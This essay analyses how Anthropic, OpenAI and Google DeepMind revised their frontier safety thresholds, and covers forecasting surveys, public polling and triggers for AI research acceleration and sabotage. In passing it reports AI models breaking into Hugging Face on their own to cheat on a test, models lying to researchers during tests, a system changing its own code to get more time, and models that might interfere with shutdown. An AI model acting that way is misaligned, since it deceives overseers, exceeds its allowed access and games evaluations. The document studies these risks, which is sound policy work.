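Anthropic made its rules more permissive and cited competition more than any new finding about safety. By Barkett and colleagues' test, this is the clearest sign of normalization in any of the three leading companies' policies. But Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must now both approve any decision to go ahead mainly because other developers pose the same risk anyway.

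Outside assessments were mostly critical. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a "rather negative" first reaction, though it finds that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. That reaction matters for coordination because a promise can persuade rivals to hold back only if they believe it.

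Anthropic rewrote its policy nine months after the biological crossing. By then it was having more trouble with a different threshold, the one for AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed it, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the most immediate misalignment risks. Although Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which did some of the work the old policy would have required. The rewrite removed the promise to stop if that work fell short.

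### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower pledges about "highly capable" models, those that cross its AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own model as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

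Neither promise applies when the evidence is mixed, which is likely to be the usual case. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, all of them safe, and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41 percent chance of getting strong evidence about all four. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

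Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a given area only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If the evidence is mixed, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic is no longer bound by its promise to delay.

OpenAI also set three conditions for lowering its safeguards: doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company must announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. The company included the clause because a rival's unguarded model would limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do.

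Outsiders can easily check the announcement, but they can't easily check the judgment about overall risk. If OpenAI's filter blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50 percent, OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 60 percent would add little danger, since a determined attacker would use the rival's model anyway. If several companies reasoned this way in turn, each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the number of weakly guarded models grew.

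OpenAI wrote this clause before it had reported any crossing. In the same document, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks without safeguards. Two months later it announced that it was approaching its "High" threshold in biology.

Google DeepMind had made its commitments conditional earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. It argued, much as Anthropic did a year later, that one company's precautions protect society only if others take them too.

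By February 2026, all three companies had clauses of the kind that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalization. But two had theirs before May 2025, when Anthropic announced the first major crossing, so months without incident after a crossing can't explain those two clauses. Competition can explain them, and so can an honest belief that unilateral restraint doesn't work.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached

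Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and three of these revisions changed the definition of a threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration of AI research as compressing two years of earlier AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which sets a higher bar because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

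In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

Version 3.4 specified that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold but AI tools keep it at ninefold, the tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain would otherwise have taken two years. But the overall rate is the same as before. Anthropic argues that the existing trend might simply continue in this case, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

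That is reasonable if the worry is sudden change, but less reassuring if the worry is that people can't check the research that models do. That problem depends on how much of the work the models are doing, not on whether something else has slowed down. A model can also meet Anthropic's threshold by being able to replace the company's entire research staff, but it could do a great deal of unchecked research before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it said overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

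Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold it introduced in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Since version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, it has covered models that can replace scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. The model must enable a well-funded team to carry out the whole process, from designing a weapon to releasing it, without recruiting such an expert, as the team would otherwise need to. The weapon must also have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

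Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely. The new wording also covers teams that don't belong to a state, but it sets a much harder test, because replacing a leading expert takes far more capability than giving substantial help. The change had little practical effect at first, because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 safeguards against novel weapons even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

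The table shows a rough coding of Anthropic's revisions.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests, no fixed margin | AI research threshold added | Seven months before the first crossing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold added for help to state weapons programs | Two months before the first crossing |
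| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders exempt from the security standard | None | Eight days before the first crossing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pledge to pause | Regular risk reports | Two weeks after Anthropic said the AI research threshold was becoming harder to rule out |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Higher bar for AI research | None | Seven months before Anthropic declared that threshold met |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | No related crossing |
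| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold requires replacing experts | Threshold no longer limited to state programs | The month before Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes gains that only offset a slowdown; fewer employees must see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Four months before Anthropic declared that threshold met |

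Seven of the eight revisions loosened something, and six tightened something. The loosening mattered more because it more often affected what Anthropic must do or when, while most of the tightening concerned reporting and review.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the rewritten AI research threshold. If the company had raised the threshold to avoid such a declaration, the attempt failed.

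### Other changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. It gave AI self-improvement its own category, with formal thresholds. It moved autonomous replication and nuclear weapons to a list for further research, and removed persuasion from the framework because the harms from persuasion did not meet its definition of severe. It also set out five criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

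In one footnote, OpenAI says that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized."

Critics have focused on how much discretion the framework leaves to OpenAI. In a 2025 paper cited by Barkett and colleagues, Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". For example, OpenAI's internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject them.

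The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached it, but paused only some of its work on the model. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. If it specified them only after seeing what Astra could do, it set the standard already knowing what it would have to give up under a strict one.

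Google DeepMind's version 3.0, released in September 2025, was mostly stricter. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and addressed models that might interfere with operators' ability to shut them down. Under the 2026 version, the company can move an alert threshold as part of its ordinary response when a model reaches it. This is sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning, provided the company moves it because of evidence about the model and not because the alerts have become a nuisance.

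### Whether quiet crossings caused the changes

Zvi Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold and the crossing seems harmless, the company will change the threshold. Discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", he notes that its threshold definitions have grown from simple statements into more detailed ones.

The record supports only part of this expectation. The threshold for known biological weapons has had the longest period without incident, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" the safeguards it introduced for it in 2025. The thresholds it rewrote in 2026 were ones it said its models had not yet crossed. NASA accepted O-ring damage after shuttles had flown safely with it, but Anthropic more often changed a rule when complying was about to become burdensome. This suggests that the burden of complying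 mattered more than reassurance from the lack of incidents.

Even this pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Anthropic published five versions in the 134 days from February 24 to July 8, 2026. On 85 percent of those days, a new version had taken effect within the previous 30 days, so almost any event in that period would have closely followed a revision. The May 2025 change is more striking because revisions were rare then. From October 2024 to February 2026, only about 5 percent of days fell within eight days after a revision.

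The same problem affects Barkett and colleagues' other proposal, to check whether revisions follow safety findings or competitive events. AI companies release models so often that nearly every revision follows some rival's release. Safety findings are almost as frequent. For a fair test, researchers would need to decide in advance which events count and how soon after an event a revision must come.

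Barkett and colleagues left the coding for future work but note that the revision histories are already public. Researchers who do it should code each change separately, since one version can loosen some commitments and tighten others. The coders should not know the date or the company, and at least two should judge each change independently, because calling a change "looser" is often a matter of opinion. The table above does not meet any of these standards.

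Anthropic's next revision may provide better evidence. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, three weeks after the company declared the AI research threshold met. Mowshowitz will have been right if several months pass without incident and the company then raises that threshold with no new evidence about the danger.

### What the policies leave out

A policy can describe a safeguard that isn't working. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules stayed in force during the eleven months when its biological filters were off for some contractors, and comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic now has to report noteworthy departures from the practices it had described and commission an outside review about once a year. But the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept anyone safe. Anthropic can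 also report only the departures it has noticed.

Companies can also be more cautious than their policies require. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

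This weakens the case for dropping the pledge, because it shows that Anthropic could accept some restraint on its own. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But a six-week delay is far easier to bear than an open-ended pause, which the old policy could have required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

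The delay also gives other companies less to coordinate around than the old pledge did. They could have read the pledge in advance, prepared for it and made matching promises. Anthropic announced the delay after deciding on it, did not tie it to a threshold, and will judge for itself in January whether to extend it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, which may contain a firmer commitment.

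## Forecasts, surveys and the charge of crying wolf

To learn whether people became less worried after the first threshold crossings, researchers have asked experts for probabilities and the public for opinions. Their surveys show little sign that worry fell in the year after May 2025, and only mixed evidence that it rose after the incidents of July 2026.

### A capability that arrived years early

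The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

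Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

This error matters because some precautions take years to arrange. The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put it at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if developers prevented users from bypassing a model's safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A company can add filters in months, but a screening law takes longer, and anyone who expected to have until 2030 had less reason to hurry.

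Once o3 had passed the test, people who agreed with the median expert should have raised their estimate to about 1.5 percent. A later survey suggests that many forecasters didn't. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

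A lack of epidemics can't justify the lower figure, since a year without one is 98.5 percent likely even at the higher risk. The second group may have been less worried to begin with, or may have thought that filters companies had since added lowered the risk. The test may also have seemed less alarming once a model had passed it.

The same forecasters did change their minds in response to an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025, including several with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second to finish all three tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 percent did. If the groups were about equal in size, about five people in the first and four in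 the second finished, which is too few to rule out that the models doubled the success rate.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after they knew the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That looks like learning, because they were responding to a direct test of the danger. They also said how they would respond if a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and their median estimate rose to 0.7 percent.

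### Experts a year after the first crossing

The institute also runs a panel that answers questions about AI roughly every month, and it has begun to repeat some of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but hardly changed among the public.

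This question is about AI's impact rather than its danger, and over half of the experts expected its overall effect on the United States to be positive. Still, anyone who had decided after a quiet year that AI was overhyped would probably have lowered their rating.

The panel's capability forecasts were also too slow again. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

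In the next round, panelists estimated the probability of actual harm. The round ended on June 10, 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The panel had not answered these questions before, so the results don't show a trend, but they provide a baseline for measuring the effect of the July incidents if the institute asks again.

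### The public before and after the incidents

Pollsters can get very different answers by changing a few words, so the most useful polls repeat a question exactly. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) both asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Gallup (2026) have each repeated a question about jobs. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) repeats a question about daily life from six months earlier.

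| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 47%, June 2025 | 46%, April 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | Gallup | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

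The first four rows cover roughly the period between the first crossing, in May 2025, and the July 2026 break-in. General concern stayed level and worry about jobs grew. The closest result to a fall in concern was in YouGov's figures, where the share expecting positive effects rose from 26 to 31 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Pew's big increase in concern came earlier, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 percent.

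General concern about AI could stay stable while the reasons for it change. If people became more afraid for their jobs and less afraid of weapons or runaway models, a survey question about AI as a whole might not show it.

The last row shows no increase between opinion before the July break-in and opinion after both the break-in and a series of public warnings about AI in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), however, reports growing concern in a poll from September 18 to 21, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar change in the United Kingdom. Both results can be right because Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life, and a person who has just heard that models broke into a company may worry more about the future without expecting more of that harm.

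In the same September poll, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found 80 percent very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The questions differed, so the lower number in September doesn't mean concern had fallen.

Political views seem to affect who becomes more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about human extinction from AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The polls are three years apart, so we can't tell how much of the rise followed the July and September events. But both groups had access to the same news, so the news alone can't explain why only liberals became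 more worried.

Levels of concern are less reliable than trends. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys with randomly chosen participants, all of which found more people negative about AI than positive. Roser leaves out polls whose participants sign themselves up, such as YouGov's, because those can be badly biased. If that bias stays about the same when YouGov repeats a question, it should mostly cancel out of the trend.

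### Concern without priority

People can believe in a danger and still do little about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the July incidents. Of these voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, while about 2 percent expected it and did. Expecting extinction therefore made little difference to voters' priorities, since roughly one in 14 of those who expected it named AI, compared with about one in 18 of the rest.

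Support for stricter rules is much broader. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On a separate question about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports similar views from a different poll. But people give up nothing by supporting a rule in a survey, and a politician who reads Jain's figures may conclude that few votes depend on such rules.

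The public also worries more about misuse than misalignment. In a Quinnipiac poll two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. A backup trigger for misalignment would therefore start with less public attention than a misuse threshold.

### What experts wanted from thresholds

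In the second half of 2024, before any of the major crossings, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements about how thresholds should work (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and a public consultation collected further views.

Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a threshold had been crossed and governments to be able to enforce the rules. They also wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause in development. Many expected companies to have conflicts of interest and perhaps to underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. By these standards, a company that can rewrite its own threshold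 shortly before a model reaches it has too much control.

Most of the participating experts also thought that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. Without an agreed response, other companies and governments have nothing definite to coordinate around.

Some participants doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may understate such doubts, because it included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate and its questions may have implied that they were. The consultation was open to the public, but its participants were not a representative sample, so the results can't show what most people want.

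### The charge of crying wolf

In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing models and the world did not end. Others have made the charge more harshly, accusing advocates of calling earlier models catastrophic. The charge combines a claim about what advocates predicted with a claim about how the public reacted.

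Defenders reply that hardly anyone made the failed predictions. The best-known warnings of 2023 were an open letter asking for a six-month pause, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, and an article in Time by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. None gave a date for a disaster or claimed that the models of the day were an immediate danger. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043. People can also call for regulation as a precaution against something that will probably not happen, though critics often treat such calls as predictions.

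The reply is mostly right about these examples, but it has two weaknesses. First, some advocates proposed rules that now look far too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended heavy controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, when Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. Although this was a proposal rather than a prediction, people who remember it may fairly count it as a false alarm. Second, Yudkowsky has declined to say when he expects disaster, so years without one can't prove him wrong or help others check his judgment.

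No one has checked every public warning, so the claim that few of them failed rests on critics having produced few examples. The biology forecasts are a fairer test because the institute recorded them before anyone knew the results. Forecasters expected models to pass the virology test much later than they did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did. Advocates who rely on the first result and skeptics who rely on the second each leave out half of the record.

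Skeptics often compare warnings about AI with those about the Y2K bug. Computers stored years as two digits, and people feared they would fail on January 1, 2000. Programmers spent years and governments spent billions fixing the fault, and little went wrong. That makes Y2K a better example of precautions that worked than of a false alarm, though many people remember the warnings as hysteria.

Roose's claim about the public had some support when he made it. In 2023, 46 percent of American adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 37 percent by March 2025, but three months later it was back to 43 percent. If people had begun to discount the warnings, many of them stopped within weeks of the first major threshold crossing, even though no disaster had occurred.

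YouGov's wording makes these figures harder to interpret. Someone who says they are "very concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or very unlikely but terrible. A fall in concern could therefore mean that people think the risk is lower, or only that they are tired of the subject.

### Whether people get used to incidents

Some observers say they adjusted to the Hugging Face break-in almost at once. They already knew that models sometimes cheat on tests and can hack, so a model that hacked a company to cheat on a test did not seem very new. They suspect that others will adjust to each incident in the same way, even as the incidents get worse.

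People can be unsurprised by such an incident without being complacent. Someone who had expected one within the year had little reason to raise their estimate when it happened. They would be complacent if they had thought beforehand that it would justify stricter safeguards, then decided that it didn't when it came.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from AI, makes a related argument in *The Lemoine Effect*. The piece is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, society has learned not to take it seriously. Its examples include models that lied to researchers during tests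 and a system that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task.

The argument doesn't hold for all alarms. Models had shown weaker hacking ability for years before July 2026, yet Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The polls don't fit the argument well either. Americans had heard warnings about extinction since at least 2023, so the argument implies that their concern should have fallen. But by 2026 liberals were considerably more concerned, and conservatives' concern had stayed about the same.

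A milder version of both claims could still be true. People might keep saying they are concerned while each new incident affects them less. Jain's voters, who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher, would fit this description. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that voters usually put prices and health care ahead of dangers they have not yet felt.

The polls are too infrequent to settle the matter. Suppose an incident raises concern by six percentage points and half of the increase fades each month. After three months less than one point is left, which a survey of 1,000 people can't detect. Pew polled in June 2026 and would miss a rise in July that had faded by the following June. To measure habituation, pollsters would need to ask about one specific danger just before and just after several incidents, and see whether the increases got smaller. They can't predict when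 incidents will happen, but a short weekly poll would measure concern shortly before and after most of them.

Such a poll would still miss the few hundred people who decide whether a company releases a model. They see many more warnings than the public does, so they have more chances to get used to them. Asking them how likely a failure is might not show whether they have, since participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments felt safer after near misses without necessarily thinking failure less likely. A company could learn more by recording what its staff did about each alert and whether they responded more slowly as alerts accumulated.

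## Triggers for misalignment risk and whether they have worked

The people who decide on releases now have backup triggers as well as misuse thresholds. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met one of these backup triggers, its AI research threshold. It had denied this three months earlier, and no public event in between explains the change.

The table lists the main triggers at the three leading developers.

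| Trigger | Condition | Main measure | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | A model could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or AI helps double the pace of progress | Benchmark scores, internal indicators, staff judgment | Anthropic, with some outside review | Delay in two narrow cases; planned work on monitoring, security and alignment |
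| Anthropic, sabotage | A system has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage | Alignment tests, tests of covert ability, monitoring | Anthropic, with some outside review | A written argument about the risk in its risk reports |
| OpenAI, AI research ("Critical") | Fully automated research | Among other signs, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
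| OpenAI, cyberattack ("High") | A high level of hacking ability | Hacking tests | Leadership, advised by the same group | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Two critical levels, for automating research and for speeding it up, with earlier alert thresholds | The company's own tests | Google DeepMind | An assessment of how close the model is, and a response plan |

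OpenAI has no formal threshold for misalignment itself. Google DeepMind also watches for models that can evade basic oversight. FutureSearch reports that the model card for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both AI research levels as not reached, and estimates a roughly 31 percent chance that a crossing will be reported before the end of 2027.

### Where the triggers fall short as tripwires

Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good tripwire. It should describe an AI ability that could plausibly cause harm and that might emerge fairly soon. The harm should be hard to prevent, since a company can adopt easy safeguards without waiting for a tripwire. The harm should also be very large, and he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. The description should be exact enough to guide the design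 of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.

The AI research triggers meet the first four criteria. Karnofsky included automated AI research in his list of six tripwires, partly because it could be an early sign of models that can do research in many other fields. Safeguards against misaligned models are hard to develop because the science of detecting and controlling misaligned behavior is young.

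These triggers fall short on the limit eval. A company could test whether a model can replace its researchers by giving it a research team's work for several months, though this would be expensive. But a doubled pace of progress isn't an ability of any one model, so nobody can test a model for it before release. OpenAI's indicator, progress at five times the 2024 pace, has the same problem. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that pace, it would by then have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate.

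A company can easily check half of the condition for sabotage, because it knows what access it has given a model. Checking the other half requires a test in which the model seems to have a real opportunity to do serious harm, and realistic tests can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A rule that requires safeguards before large-scale internal use may take effect too late if a model escapes during testing.

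Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement, transparency and accountability for others to work out. A trigger could therefore meet all five of his criteria and still change nothing when a model crosses it.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

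METR, the outside reviewer, accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. This included METR's own tests and, again, the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Relying partly on a lack of reports was reasonable here, since people would probably notice if a model automated a whole field. They would be much less likely to notice a partial speed-up inside one company.

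Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so it judged that the threshold had not been met. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. One reason was that models scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for the tests to show further improvement.

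A private version of the report expressed even less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it still considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

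METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it omitted how close the judgment was.

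METR also studied Anthropic's pace of progress directly, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. The team did not ask to try unreleased models. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

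The threshold of two is well inside that interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The policy also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI. If the pace was 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

METR saw evidence beyond the index. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

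### A doubled pace and a tenfold speed-up

Anthropic's threshold concerns the progress of its models, and doubling that progress requires its researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still triples, efficiency must improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one.

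Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments contribute equally, so that the pace of efficiency gains depends on the square root of each:

pace = √(labor × experiments)

To triple the pace without more computing power for experiments, labor must then rise ninefold. Cotra's range for this step is roughly fourfold to ninefold. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, though she calls this very uncertain.

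Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. This is weak support, because METR has found that people struggle to judge such speed-ups. Her conclusion that the threshold had already been crossed depends more on METR's report than on this arithmetic.

The pace surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Scores from unreleased models ruled out a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, an explanation that Mowshowitz says was still arguable from public models alone. An outsider who sees only public models may therefore not notice for months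 that a threshold has been crossed.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic disclosed the crossing in the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public, rather than in a safety report. It amended those documents twice in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August 14 | The threshold is not met |
| October 26 | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
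| November 2 | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
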